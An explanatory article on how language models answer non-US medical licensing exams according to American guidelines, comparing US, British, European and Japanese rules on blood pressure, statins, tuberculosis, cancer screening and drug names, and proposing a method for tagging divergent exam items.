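# Language-model errors on non-US medical exams that follow American clinical practice

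## What is a US-matching error on a non-US exam?

A US-matching error is a language model's answer on a non-US medical exam that is wrong according to the exam's official answer key but agrees with an identifiable American guideline, drug name, threshold or schedule. The same answer could be correct in an American hospital.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Researchers often test them on medical exams, which already have answer keys and human results for comparison. According to *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*, most of the published evidence comes from English-language exams such as the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). A good score on those exams is weak evidence that a model will do well in countries with different terminology,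 common diseases and guidelines. Collections of questions now exist for Sweden, China and Japan, and Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024) added one of more than 22,000 questions from Poland in *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer*. On exams like these, a model can give a wrong answer because it follows another country's rules.

### How an exam item works

Examiners call a question together with its options an "item". NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021), from the American board that helps write the USMLE, describes the most common format. The item opens with a vignette, usually a short description of a patient, followed by a lead-in, which is the question itself. The options come next, with one correct answer and three to seven wrong ones, called distractors.

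A distractor can be a plausible answer, as long as experts agree that another option is better. In one of NBME's examples, a 32-year-old man's limbs have grown weaker over four days, soon after a respiratory infection. The correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the other four diagnoses are possible but less likely. Experts in Japan and the United States will probably agree on a diagnosis like this one, but which drug they choose, or the point at which they consider a measurement a disease, can depend on where they work.

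Examiners use national guidance to decide which answer is correct, because a licensing exam admits people to practice in one country. PLAB 1, the British regulator's exam for doctors who qualified abroad, has 180 questions with five options each. According to the General Medical Council's *What is the PLAB 1 exam?*, these "relate to current best practice in the UK", and candidates must answer from published evidence, not from their own workplace's arrangements.

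The link between answer key and clinical guideline is easiest to see in the Medical Schools Council's *MLA AKT Practice Paper Part 1* (2025), a practice exam for British students that prints a justification under each answer. One item asks which class of drug a doctor should add for a 76-year-old woman who takes amlodipine but still has high blood pressure and is losing protein in her urine. The key gives an ACE inhibitor, and the justification cites the hypertension guideline of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England. Another item asks which nerve root a man has damaged if his big toe tingles and he cannot walk on his heel. Its justification cites no guideline because the anatomy is the same everywhere.

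Of the first fifty items in that paper, six link to NICE guidance. This count is rough, because a treatment item can rest on British practice without including a link. It also overstates how often American and British guidance could disagree, since one of the six is about which antibiotic to use for MRSA in the blood, and an American doctor would also choose vancomycin. A *divergent item* is one for which American guidance and the local guidance behind the answer key give different answers. A model that followed American practice throughout would still get most of such a paper right.

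Grzybowski and colleagues gave each model the exam questions, with a brief introduction explaining that this was a single-choice exam for medical professionals, and reported the percentage of answers that matched the key. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 89.4% on the final exam for Polish medical graduates. The pass mark is 56% of 200 questions, so a candidate can pass with 88 wrong answers. Examiners set such marks for human candidates. The PLAB 1 pass mark, for example, reflects the knowledge a doctor needs for safe practice at the level of the second foundation year, according to the General Medical Council's *External examiner report 2024*. Readers can't tell from a pass or a percentage which questions the model missed.

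### One patient, several ways to be wrong

Consider an invented item from a British exam.

> A 52-year-old man attends his GP for a routine check. He is well and takes no medicines. His clinic blood pressure is 134/84 mmHg, and two earlier clinic readings were almost the same. Which description fits best?
>
> A. Low blood pressure
> B. No hypertension
> C. Stage 1 hypertension
> D. Stage 2 hypertension
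> E. Hypertensive emergency

The key says B. In Britain the threshold for diagnosis is a clinic reading of 140/90, as Jones, McCormack and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosis and management of hypertension in adults*, report. In the United States stage 1 hypertension covers 130 to 139 for the upper figure or 80 to 89 for the lower, according to the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025), and this patient qualifies on both. (A British GP need not ignore the reading. NICE's *Update information* records a recommendation, new in February 2026, to offer advice on healthy living to people with raised blood pressure but no diagnosis of hypertension.)

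A model answers C on a divergent item. C is wrong according to the key but fits the American cut-off, so this is a US-matching error. A reader can establish this from the key and the two guidelines, without examining the model. The answer sheet does not show why the model chose C. At least four things can go wrong on an item like this.

| Cause | Definition | On the blood-pressure item |
|---|---|---|
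| Missing local rule | The model cannot state the local rule even on request, and gives another country's rule | Asked for the British cut-off, it replies 130/80 |
| Unused local rule | The model can state the local rule on request, but does not apply it unprompted | Asked for the British cut-off, it correctly replies 140/90, yet it chose C in the exam |
| Reasoning error | The model has the relevant facts, but draws the wrong conclusion or overlooks part of the question | It writes that hypertension starts at 140/90, misreads 134 as 143, and chooses C |
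| Plain knowledge gap | The model lacks the fact, and its wrong answer matches no other country's rule | It chooses D, and on request gives a cut-off that no country uses |

Three of the four rows end in option C. "US-matching" describes the answer, while "missing" and "unused" describe a cause, so an error can have both kinds of label. If the model gives 130/80 as the British cut-off, for example, the error matches American practice and also reflects a gap in the model's knowledge of the British rule. In a "plain knowledge gap", the model has not substituted a foreign rule for the one it lacks.

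Reasoning errors of the same general type as the misreading in the table also occur in real exam studies. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* includes the category "reasoning error despite factual accuracy". These errors were more frequent when the instructions were in English than when they matched the language of the question. The suggested explanation is that the model translated German questions into English internally and lost some meaning. The sample was too small for a statistical test.

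Human translators can also introduce errors. If one of them turned "no hypertension" into "normal blood pressure", option B would look doubtful to a careful reader, and C would look more likely. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Grzybowski and colleagues removed 436 questions from their Polish collection because they contained images or no longer agreed with current medical knowledge. A model that contradicts an outdated key may be giving the answer that is now correct.

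Some items cannot produce a US-matching error. Suppose the lead-in asked which British body registers the doctor who saw this patient, with five British bodies as options. This would be a *local-only item*, a question on national law, institutions or statistics for which no option represents American practice. A model may still do badly on such items, quite possibly because it has read too little about Britain.

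A US-matching error also has to match American practice in particular. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark called Africa Health Check, on which medical models defaulted to Western treatments where local health systems would prescribe others. A doctor in Paris might have given the same answers, so these errors aren't necessarily US-matching. Error analyses of exams often use similarly broad categories, such as "country-specific" errors, which can't be used to count US-matching errors.

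The model's answer can also depend on the instructions. A *neutral prompt* contains only the exam question, with no instruction naming a country or guideline. A *country prompt* adds such an instruction, for example "answer according to NICE guidance". If the answer then changes from C to B, the model had probably already learned the British rule. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found a similar shift outside the exam setting. Asked in English about a patient's symptoms, a model recommended the emergency room in 30% of its replies. When the same English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the figure fell to 6.7%. The model had evidently learned more than one country's practices, and when no place was stated, its answers followed the language of the prompt.

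### Why American rules might come first

Developers seldom disclose what they train their models on, so every explanation of these errors is an inference. The usual explanation starts with language. Grzybowski and colleagues expect a model trained mostly on English text to reflect the diseases and guidelines of English-speaking countries. Language alone doesn't explain why a model would follow American guidelines over British ones, since the UK's NICE also publishes in English.

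The other half of the explanation is the large share of American sources in English medical writing. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) collects the available evidence. English made up 93% of the training text for earlier GPT models. In a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines, American papers accounted for 30.6% of the citations, and no other country reached 15%, even in its own national guidelines. According to the paper, many of the people developers pay to rate a model's answers also judge them by American rules. American question banks may also contribute, because developers have long reported scores on licensing questions and have a motive to train on similar material, but outsiders cannot check how much of it was used to train any given model.

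Bazerbachi and colleagues also wrote thirty short cases in brain and spine imaging for which an American guideline conflicts with a French, British, Canadian or European one, and gave them to three models without naming a guideline. OpenAI's o3, the French Mistral Large and the Chinese DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. When the questions were in French, they did so in 24 to 26. If the preference came from American engineers, the French and Chinese models should have shown less of it, so the group suggests that it comes from the body of text that all three developers draw on.

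That is a reasonable reading, but their "almost certainly" about the role of unbalanced training data is stronger than the evidence supports, because they did not compare models trained on different mixtures of text. None of the conflicting guidelines was Chinese, either, so the result doesn't show how DeepSeek R1 would handle a conflict between American and Chinese guidelines. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), GPT-5 was better than three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and two Qwen models, at naming the relevant guideline from most regions and institutions, but not from the Chinese Mainland. Training data does seem to make a difference, but this support is indirect, because the test covered the titles of guidelines and not their use on a patient, and no model named more than 60% of the titles correctly for any region.

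### Why the cause matters

If two models each score 96 out of 100, one may have missed four anatomy questions while the other gave the American answer to four divergent items. A hospital in Manchester would want to know which model made the American errors, but the scores don't show this. Similar scores like these are now normal among the best models. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national exam. Each gave roughly 22 to 35 wrong answers, and a physician and a medical student had to read them to find out what was wrong.

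The remedies also differ. If a model can state the local rule but didn't apply it, adding a sentence that names the country to the prompt may be enough. That sentence doesn't help a model that gives 130/80 when asked for the British figure, which needs the guideline's text or a search that finds it. None of these addresses a misreading of 134 as 143. If the answer key is out of date, the key needs updating.

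Bazerbachi and colleagues compared three of these measures on their imaging cases. When the prompt named the non-American guideline to follow, the models followed it in only 30% to 37% of cases, against 77% to 87% for American guidelines. Compliance with non-American guidelines rose to between 50% and 80% with web search, and to between 80% and 90% with the full guideline attached. A model that could already state the rule should have needed only the guideline's name, so the models seem not to have known the rules. This is not proof, because the researchers did not ask the models to recite the guidelines first, and a model may be able to state a rule and still fail to follow it. All three models also date from late 2024 or early 2025.

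Newer models show a smaller version of the same problem. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 731 pairs of cases, each with an American and an international version of the correct management. Although the prompt stated the region, the models scored 11.1 percentage points lower on the international versions. Giving them the full text of the matching regional guidance raised the international scores by 18.9 points and cut the gap to 5.4. The gap is not a rate of US-matching errors, because the cases were open-ended rather than exam items and the international reference texts draw partly on American guidelines.

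Their analysis also shows that the wording of an answer can be a poor guide to the cause of an error. On the international cases, a model might mention a 999 transfer or Hartmann's solution, the British name for a common intravenous fluid, and still apply criteria more typical of the United States.

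## Where do American practice and local answer keys give different answers?

Most disagreements between American and local guidance are about thresholds, such as the reading at which to diagnose a disease, the age at which to start screening, or the risk at which to prescribe. Others arise because countries license and pay for different drugs. Bergamaschi and colleagues used 354 American topics from *BMJ Best Practice*, a British reference work for clinicians, and could pair 82 (23%) with an international edition covering the same topic under different regional recommendations. That figure is a rough guide to how common the disagreements are, but the share of exam items with different answers is probably lower, because doctors everywhere make many of the same decisions even within those 82 topics.

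### Blood pressure

The man in the invented British item has a reading of 134/84 mmHg, which counts as hypertension in the United States but in none of the other places compared here. The current American guideline, issued in 2025 by the American Heart Association (AHA), the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and eleven other societies, sets the threshold at 130/80. *European Hypertension Guidelines* reports that the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), in 2024, and the separate European Society of Hypertension (ESH), in 2023, kept the older threshold of 140/90. The Chinese Hypertension League also uses 140/90, according to *Association analysis of weight-adjusted waist index with hypertension and its subtypes*.

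England adds a step between a high clinic reading and a diagnosis of hypertension. In NICE's *Hypertension in adults*, a 2019 summary, a clinic reading of 140/90 leads to either home measurements or ambulatory monitoring, in which the patient wears a cuff that takes readings through the day. The doctor diagnoses hypertension if those readings average at least 135/85. The Japanese column below follows the 2019 categories of the Japanese Society of Hypertension (JSH), which *Population attributable fraction of all-cause mortality due to non-normal blood pressure* lists in full.

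| Clinic reading | United States (AHA/ACC 2025) | Europe (ESC 2024) | Japan (JSH 2019) | England (NICE 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118/76 | Normal | Elevated | Normal | No hypertension |
| 126/76 | Elevated | Elevated | High normal | No hypertension |
| 134/84 | Stage 1 hypertension | Elevated | Elevated | No hypertension |
| 146/92 | Stage 2 hypertension | Hypertension | Grade I hypertension | Stage 1 hypertension, if readings outside the clinic average 135/85 to 149/94 |

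The same terms also have different meanings. "Elevated" covers a different range in each of the first three columns. A reading of 134/84 is stage 1 in Chicago, while a reading of 146/92 could be stage 1 in Leeds. The ESH bases its stages on whether the patient has organ damage, diabetes, or heart or kidney disease. A British question about staging could describe a woman with a clinic reading of 146/92 and a daytime average of 141/88. The correct answer in the key would be stage 1. A US-trained reader would choose stage 2, although doctors in both countries agree that she has hypertension.

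Japan chose 140/90 mainly for practical reasons, not because it read the evidence differently. Ohya (大屋, 2025), chair of the committee that wrote the 2025 Japanese guideline, explains in the radio talk *高血圧管理・治療ガイドライン 2025* why Japan did not adopt the American cut-off. Health checks, clinical care and insurance all use 140/90, and the committee feared that a new number would cause confusion before the public had accepted it. He adds that in Japanese data people between 130/80 and 140/90 have about twice as much heart disease and stroke as people at 120/80, and that doctors must take some action for them. A Japanese item that asks for the *diagnosis* at 134/84 therefore has a different answer under American practice. If it asks for the next step in a healthy patient and the key is advice on diet and exercise, an American doctor would give the same answer.

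**When to prescribe.** According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the American guideline, everyone whose blood pressure averages 140/90 or more should start a drug. People with an average from 130/80 to just below 140/90 should also start one if they have cardiovascular disease, a previous stroke, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, or a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 7.5% on the PREVENT calculator. Others in that range first try three to six months of lifestyle change, and start a drug if their pressure is still 130/80 or above.

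NICE recommends starting drug treatment at a higher blood pressure than American guidelines do. For confirmed stage 1 hypertension in people under 80, it advises doctors to discuss a drug if the patient has organ damage, cardiovascular disease, kidney disease, diabetes or a ten-year risk of at least 10%. Doctors may also consider one for patients under 60 whose risk is below 10%. For a 50-year-old with type 2 diabetes, healthy kidneys and repeated clinic readings of 134/84, an American doctor would prescribe a blood pressure drug, but a British answer key would not include one.

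European and American guidelines on high blood pressure differ less in treatment than in diagnosis. According to a European Renal Association commentary on the 2025 AHA/ACC guideline, they mostly agree on who should take medication. The exception is lower-risk people whose readings stay between 130/80 and 139/89 after lifestyle changes. Under the American guideline, a drug is reasonable for these people, while the European one does not call for it. An exam question about treating a high-risk patient at 136/86 might therefore have the same answer in the US and Spain, even though doctors in the two countries would record different diagnoses.

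American practice and a local answer key can also differ on when to start drug treatment. The 2025 Japanese guideline gives doctors one month to decide whether a patient newly diagnosed with high blood pressure needs a drug. Earlier editions had them try lifestyle changes for about three months. For an otherwise healthy patient at 144/92, a US-trained reader would choose to prescribe at once.

Guidelines on blood pressure targets have moved closer together, and several exam items whose American and local answers differed a few years ago now have the same answer. The American target is below 130/80 for all adults, with allowances for pregnancy, institutional care and limited life expectancy. The 2019 Japanese guideline set a target of below 130/80 for people under 75 and for anyone with conditions such as diabetes or kidney disease, and below 140/90 for everyone else, according to *Blood pressure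 status, JSH 2019-based control rate, and associated factors*. *Key highlights of the Japanese Society of Hypertension Guidelines* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition lowered the target to below 130/80 for all groups. Under the Japanese guidelines, a healthy 78-year-old with a treated pressure of 136/78 was therefore at target in 2024 but above it in 2025.

*Ikigai in aging hearts*, a review of heart care for older people in Japan, notes that the ESC, Japanese and American guidelines now share the 130/80 goal for older adults who can tolerate it. Recent guidelines from other Asian countries have the same goal for most patients, according to the *Asian expert consensus on high-quality hypertension management*. NICE's 2019 targets are the exception, at below 140/90 under the age of 80 and below 150/90 from 80. If an 84-year-old woman in Cardiff takes one drug and has a clinic reading of 146/84,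 the correct answer is to leave her treatment unchanged under the British key, but to add a second drug under the American guideline. The American guideline also encourages patients to get their systolic pressure below 120, while the ESH advises doctors against aiming that low.

For hypertension of 140/90 or above, American doctors start with two drugs from different classes, preferably in one pill. NICE recommends starting with one. People with type 2 diabetes and most people under 55 get an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker. Patients without type 2 diabetes who are 55 or over, or of Black African or African-Caribbean origin, get a calcium-channel blocker such as amlodipine. For a 60-year-old man without diabetes who needs treatment, the British key is amlodipine alone, and a distractor that pairs amlodipine with an ACE inhibitor would attract anyone trained in the United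 States.

Japan counts beta-blockers among its five main groups of blood pressure drugs and suggests them for younger patients with a fast pulse and a lot of stress. England uses them only at the fourth step, when three drugs have failed to control hypertension. The American guideline also doesn't recommend them as first-line treatment unless the patient has another reason to take one, such as heart failure. An American answer would therefore also match practice in England, so a reader could not tell from the chosen option alone which country's rule the model had followed.

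American and British answers differ less when blood pressure is very high. For a patient with a reading above 180/120 mmHg but no sign of organ damage, American doctors start or increase tablets without admitting the patient, and NICE asks for a repeat reading within seven days. Admission for intravenous treatment is a common distractor and is wrong in both countries.

### Statins in type 2 diabetes

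Statins lower cholesterol, which reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. American guidelines recommend a moderate-intensity statin for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. In Britain, the doctor first estimates the patient's ten-year risk with a calculator called QRISK3 and routinely offers a statin if that risk is 10% or higher.

Bergamaschi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a 46-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes, few other risk factors and a QRISK3 score of 4.5%. She would start a statin under the American edition of *BMJ Best Practice* but not under the international edition, which follows NICE here. On a British exam, "start atorvastatin 20 mg" would be the tempting wrong option.

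The American and British rules may agree if the patient is older. QRISK3 scores rise steeply with age, so many people in their sixties with type 2 diabetes are above 10% and should be offered a statin under both rules. An examiner who wanted to test the British rule would have to choose a younger patient or state the score. Patient preference makes the difference between the rules slightly less clear, because since 2023 NICE has told doctors not to refuse a statin to an informed patient just because the score is under 10%. A question about what to offer *routinely* still has a clear answer, but the rules may not diverge if the question describes a patient who has read about statins and wants one.

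The Japan Atherosclerosis Society's 2022 guideline takes a third approach. It places people with diabetes in a high-risk group and sets a target for their LDL cholesterol, with diet and exercise first and drugs if they don't reach it. A Japanese exam question is likely to give the LDL value, which a reader who goes by age alone would overlook.

### Tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is rare in the United States and common in many of the countries whose exams researchers use, so tuberculosis policies differ more than policies on most other infections.

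The tuberculosis vaccine, BCG, is the simplest case. India and Brazil give it to newborns, and the World Health Organization's 2018 position paper recommends a dose at birth in countries where tuberculosis is common. Japan gives it before a baby's first birthday, usually between five and eight months. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does not recommend it routinely. If a question asked which vaccines a healthy baby in São Paulo should receive in the maternity ward, a US-trained reader would choose a list without BCG.

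Britain, like the United States, does not routinely give BCG to all babies, so a British exam question about a low-risk baby has the same answer under either country's practice. Britain ended routine BCG for schoolchildren in 2005 and now offers the vaccine to babies at higher risk, for example those with a parent or grandparent from a country with at least 40 tuberculosis cases a year per 100,000 people.

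The vaccine also complicates the skin test. A nurse injects a small amount of protein from the bacterium into the skin, then measures the hard swelling two or three days later. BCG can produce a swelling in someone without the infection, so students often learn to discount a positive test in a vaccinated person. The CDC and Britain's current NICE guideline, from 2016, both advise clinicians to read the result the same way whether or not the person has had BCG. Older British guidance raised the threshold for vaccinated people to 15 mm.

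American and British practice still differ on the size of skin-test swelling that counts as positive. The American threshold is 5 mm, 10 mm or 15 mm, depending on the person's risk, and the British one is 5 mm. Suppose a healthy student arrived from India last year, had BCG as a baby and has a 7 mm swelling. In Britain the test is positive. In the United States the threshold for recent arrivals from countries with a lot of tuberculosis is 10 mm, so a US-trained reader would choose "negative". If the student had lived with a patient who had infectious tuberculosis, the American threshold would be 5 mm and both answers would be "positive". Brazil also uses 5 mm for such contacts. Since 2017 American guidance has preferred a blood test over the skin test in people who have had BCG, so "repeat with a blood test" can also be an option that matches US practice.

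A person with latent infection carries the bacterium without being ill, and treatment prevents later disease. The options overlap so much that the regimen alone often can't separate the countries:

- The CDC's 2020 guidance prefers three courses: isoniazid with rifapentine once a week for three months, rifampin daily for four months, or isoniazid with rifampin daily for three months. Six or nine months of isoniazid alone is an alternative.
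- NICE (2016) offers isoniazid with rifampicin for three months, or isoniazid alone for six.
- India's 2021 guidance offers isoniazid for six months or the weekly course with rifapentine.
- The World Health Organization accepts all of these, and a one-month daily course of isoniazid with rifapentine as well.

Three months of isoniazid and rifampicin is correct in both Britain and the United States. American practice gives a different answer to a British or Indian item if the key is six months of isoniazid and one of the distractors is four months of rifampicin, which the CDC ranks higher. If the distractors were all obviously inadequate courses, a US-trained reader would get the item right without knowing either country's policy.

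### Cancer screening

Screening rules apply to healthy people at average risk and consist almost entirely of ages and intervals, so they are easy to turn into exam questions. The main American source is the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel whose recommendations largely determine which preventive services insurers must cover.

For breast cancer, the American panel has recommended a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74 since 2024. Japan's national programme also offers one every two years from 40, but the English programme invites women every three years from 50 until their 71st birthday. A 42-year-old without symptoms who asks about routine screening would therefore be told to start in the United States or Japan and to wait in England. Before 2024, the American panel recommended routine screening from 50 and left screening in the forties to individual choice, so whether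 the American and local answers differ depends on when the exam question was written. It also depends on which American body the reader follows, because the American Cancer Society recommends yearly mammograms from 45.

Cervical screening differs between the United States, England and Japan. In 2018 the American panel recommended a smear test every three years from age 21 to 29. From 30 to 65, women can continue with that or have a human papillomavirus (HPV) test every five years, with or without a smear. England tests for HPV from about 25 to 64, and in July 2025 it lengthened the interval for women under 50 with a negative test from three years to five. Japan offers a smear every two years from age 20, although since 2024 its municipalities may use an HPV test every five years for women from 30 to 60. A US-trained reader would therefore choose a smear every three years for a 22-year-old,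 but she is too young for screening in England and would be offered a smear every two years in Japan. The American panel published a draft revision in December 2024, so anyone tagging a cervical item should check which edition applied.

The American panel's 2021 recommendation is to start colorectal screening at 45 and continue it routinely to 75, with a yearly stool test, a colonoscopy every ten years or one of several other methods. England sends people a stool test every two years from age 50 to 74, having lowered the starting age from 60 in steps between 2021 and 2025. Japan's programme offers a yearly stool test from 40. The US-matching distractors would be "from 45" and "colonoscopy every ten years" on a Japanese exam, and "from 45" and "yearly stool test" on an English one.

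None of this applies to a patient with symptoms. A 46-year-old with rectal bleeding and weight loss needs investigation in every one of these countries, and a model that answers "too young for screening" has made a reasoning error.

### Drug names, local drugs and units

Sometimes two countries recommend the same drug under different names. American texts use United States Adopted Names, while most other countries use the World Health Organization's international nonproprietary names. Acetaminophen is paracetamol, albuterol is salbutamol, rifampin is rifampicin and meperidine is pethidine. *BMJ Best Practice* changes these names between its American and international editions, and Bergamaschi and colleagues, who used software to find real conflicts between the two editions, had it ignore such differences of style.

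Different names for the same drug should count as the same answer. They seldom affect multiple-choice results, because the model picks from printed options, but they can matter when the model writes its own answer. If the key is "salbutamol" and the grader marks "albuterol" wrong, the grader has made the error. Drug names alone are also weak evidence of American influence. Japanese doctors say "acetaminophen", so a model that uses the word in a Japanese answer is following local usage.

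Brand names need more care because the products they refer to can differ. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 health consultations for Japan from HealthBench, a collection with doctor-written criteria for grading a model's replies. In one case, about a cough syrup, the Japanese product contains different ingredients, so changing only the name in the original criterion would have penalized a model for an accurate statement. The team had to rewrite the criterion's logic as well.

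They also measured how often such changes matter. Eighteen models answered the consultations, and an automated grader scored the answers using both the adapted criteria and a plain machine translation of the originals. On criteria with changed text, the verdict changed in 17.7% of cases. Grading again changed 7.3% of verdicts, so the adaptation probably accounts for about ten percentage points. Some of the changes only improved the wording, and the consultations were not exam items, but the result suggests that translating a question without adapting its medical assumptions can affect how answers are graded.

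Then there are real differences of treatment. One of the Japanese team's examples concerns patients who must pause warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The original criterion expected enoxaparin, an injection, and the Japanese version expects ordinary (unfractionated) heparin. A few others are well known:

- British doctors treat uncomplicated cellulitis, a skin infection, with flucloxacillin. It is not on sale in the United States, where cephalexin is a common choice.
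- Brazilians buy dipyrone without a prescription for pain and fever. The United States withdrew it in the 1970s because it can, rarely, cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells.
- Japan has approved edaravone for acute stroke. In the United States it has approval only for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the motor nerves.

On items like these, a US-trained reader may reject the correct drug because it looks unfamiliar or unsafe, and choose a familiar one. If the options for the cellulitis item are flucloxacillin, cefalexin and three drugs for other infections, choosing cefalexin is a US-matching error. If cefalexin were not listed, most American readers would work out that flucloxacillin is a penicillin and answer correctly.

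Converting units, like converting names, should not change the answer. The diagnostic threshold for diabetes is the same in Britain and the United States, whether fasting glucose is reported as 7.0 mmol/L or 126 mg/dL, and whether glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, is reported as 48 mmol/mol or 6.5%. Japan, like the United States, reports glucose in mg/dL. Dietary limits for salt and sodium also need converting. The Japanese limit for people with high blood pressure is 6 g of salt a day, which contains about 2,400 mg of sodium, nearly the same as the American limit of 2,300 mg of sodium. A model that confuses grams of salt with grams of sodium has made a reasoning error rather than followed American practice.

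### How to tag an item as divergent

The table lists where an exam item can distinguish American from local practice. The last column matters as much as the others, because the American and local rules conflict only in a narrow range and most patients fall outside it.

| Decision | American rule | Local rules | US-matching wrong option | No conflict when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose hypertension | From 130/80 (AHA/ACC 2025) | From 140/90: NICE 2019 (with confirmation), ESC 2024, JSH 2019 and 2025 | "Stage 1 hypertension" at 134/84 | The reading is below 130/80, or the item asks only whether a patient with confirmed hypertension has it |
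| Start a blood pressure drug | From 130/80 at high risk, from 140/90 for all | NICE 2019: after confirmed hypertension, mostly by risk. ESC 2024: below 140/90 only at high risk | "Start a drug" at 134/84 in a British patient with diabetes | The patient has confirmed hypertension and high risk |
| Blood pressure target | Below 130/80 | NICE 2019: below 140/90, or 150/90 from age 80. JSH 2019: below 140/90 for some people aged 75 or over | "Add a second drug" for an 84-year-old at 146/84 | The key follows JSH 2025 |
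| Statin in type 2 diabetes | Everyone aged 40 to 75 | NICE: routinely from a QRISK3 score of 10% | "Start a statin" at 46 with a score of 4.5% | The score is 10% or more |
| BCG | Not routine (CDC) | At birth in India and Brazil, in the first year in Japan | A vaccine list without BCG | The item is about a low-risk British baby |
| Tuberculosis skin test | 5, 10 or 15 mm by risk (CDC) | NICE 2016: 5 mm. Brazil: 5 mm for contacts | "Negative" at 7 mm in a recent arrival in Britain | The person is a recent contact |
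| Latent tuberculosis | Short courses with rifapentine or rifampin first (CDC 2020) | NICE 2016: two drugs for three months, or isoniazid for six. India 2021: isoniazid for six months, or a weekly course | "Rifampicin for four months" | The key is a course that both countries prefer |
| Breast screening | Every 2 years from 40 (Task Force 2024) | England: every 3 years from 50. Japan: every 2 years from 40 | "Mammogram now" for an English 42-year-old | The exam is Japanese |
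| Cervical screening | Smear every 3 years from 21 (Task Force 2018) | England: HPV test from about 25. Japan: smear every 2 years from 20 | "Smear now" for an English 22-year-old | The options test neither the starting age, the method nor the interval |
| Colorectal screening | From 45, several methods (Task Force 2021) | England: stool test every 2 years from 50. Japan: yearly stool test from 40 | "Start at 45" | The patient has symptoms |
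| Skin infection | Cephalexin is a common choice | Britain: flucloxacillin | "Cefalexin" | No American first choice is among the options |

Population researchers already do something similar with blood pressure. *Trends in the hypertension care cascade under dual guideline criteria in Peru* applies the American and ESH definitions to the same national surveys, and uses the term "ACC/AHA vs. ESH discordance zone" for the people whom only the American cut-off reclassifies. An exam item is divergent when its patient falls in such a zone *and* the question depends on it. Tagging an item as divergent takes five steps.

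1. Write down the local rule behind the key, with the issuing body and the year of the edition in force on the exam date.
2. Write down the American rule in force on the same date, also with its body and year. Where American bodies disagree, name the one used.
3. Convert drug names and units. If the two rules now give the same answer, the item is not divergent.
4. Apply both rules to the patient in the vignette, with this age, these readings and this risk. Tag the item as divergent only if the answers differ.
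5. Check whether the American answer is among the options. If it is, record its letter. If it isn't, leave the item out of any count of US-matching errors, because no choice could produce one.

Software can do part of steps 1 and 2, but step 4 needs a clinician. Hisada and colleagues had a language model draft the Japanese adaptations and specialists check them. The model reliably made simple substitutions, such as replacing AHA blood pressure stages with the Japanese ones, but changes to the structure of a criterion needed a doctor's judgement. Deciding whether the answer to a vignette depends on a threshold, or whether the vignette merely mentions a number, is closer to changing a criterion's structure than to simple substitution.

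The years matter because guidelines change quickly. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared American *BMJ Best Practice* topics from December 2025 with the same topics in September 2026. Of 283 revised topics, 140 contained a substantive clinical change. One example is a 57-year-old man with blood pressure in the American stage 1 range and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 8.4%. Until 2025, the American risk threshold for starting a drug in that range was 10%, so he would have received only lifestyle advice. Now he should also receive a drug. Someone who tagged a British item about him in 2024 could have found that neither country recommended a drug. Under the 2025 American edition, the same item is divergent, although the question and the British key haven't changed.

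A model may also have learned an edition that was current in neither country on the exam date, so the previous American edition is worth recording next to the current one, particularly for items written within a year or two of a change. For the man above, the full tag on a British item would be "NICE 2019, no drug; AHA/ACC 2025, drug, option C; AHA/ACC 2017, no drug". A model that chooses C has given the current American answer, but one that chooses the key may have learned either the British rule or the earlier American one.

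## What have error analyses of Japanese exams found?

Researchers who reviewed models' wrong answers on Japanese exams found that many concerned Japanese law, institutions or statistics. They described nine wrong answers in enough detail to compare with American practice, and none of the nine clearly matches it. No team was looking for errors that match American practice, though, so these nine examples are weak evidence of how common such errors are.

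Most of the evidence comes from the national licensing exam, which medical students take in the final year of a six-year degree. It has 400 questions, nearly all with five options. Some options are "prohibited" (禁忌肢) because they describe something a doctor in Japan must never do. A candidate who picks more than two or three of these, depending on the year, fails whatever the total score.

### GPT-4 on the 2023 licensing exam

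Tanaka, Nakata and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination*, tested GPT-4 on 262 questions without images from the February 2023 exam. GPT-4 translated each question into plain English and then answered the translation. It scored 82.7% on the essential questions and 77.2% on the rest, slightly above the pass marks of 80.0% and 74.6%.

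GPT-4 got 56 questions wrong. The team put 33 of these errors (58.9%) down to insufficient medical knowledge, 17 (30.4%) to missing information about Japan's medical system and 4 to arithmetic. Of the other two, one was a translation problem and one was a missing answer. (*Correction* (2026) changes several scores from an earlier exam that the team used for practice, but none of these figures.)

Of the 17 questions that make up the 30.4%, 14 were on public health, with one each on clinical research, emergency medicine and psychiatry. According to Tanaka and colleagues, GPT-4 had trouble with Japanese medical law, guidance from the health ministry, and guidelines, especially on public health. Questions about a country's laws and ministries are usually local-only items, so the 30.4% does not measure how often GPT-4's errors came from following foreign practice.

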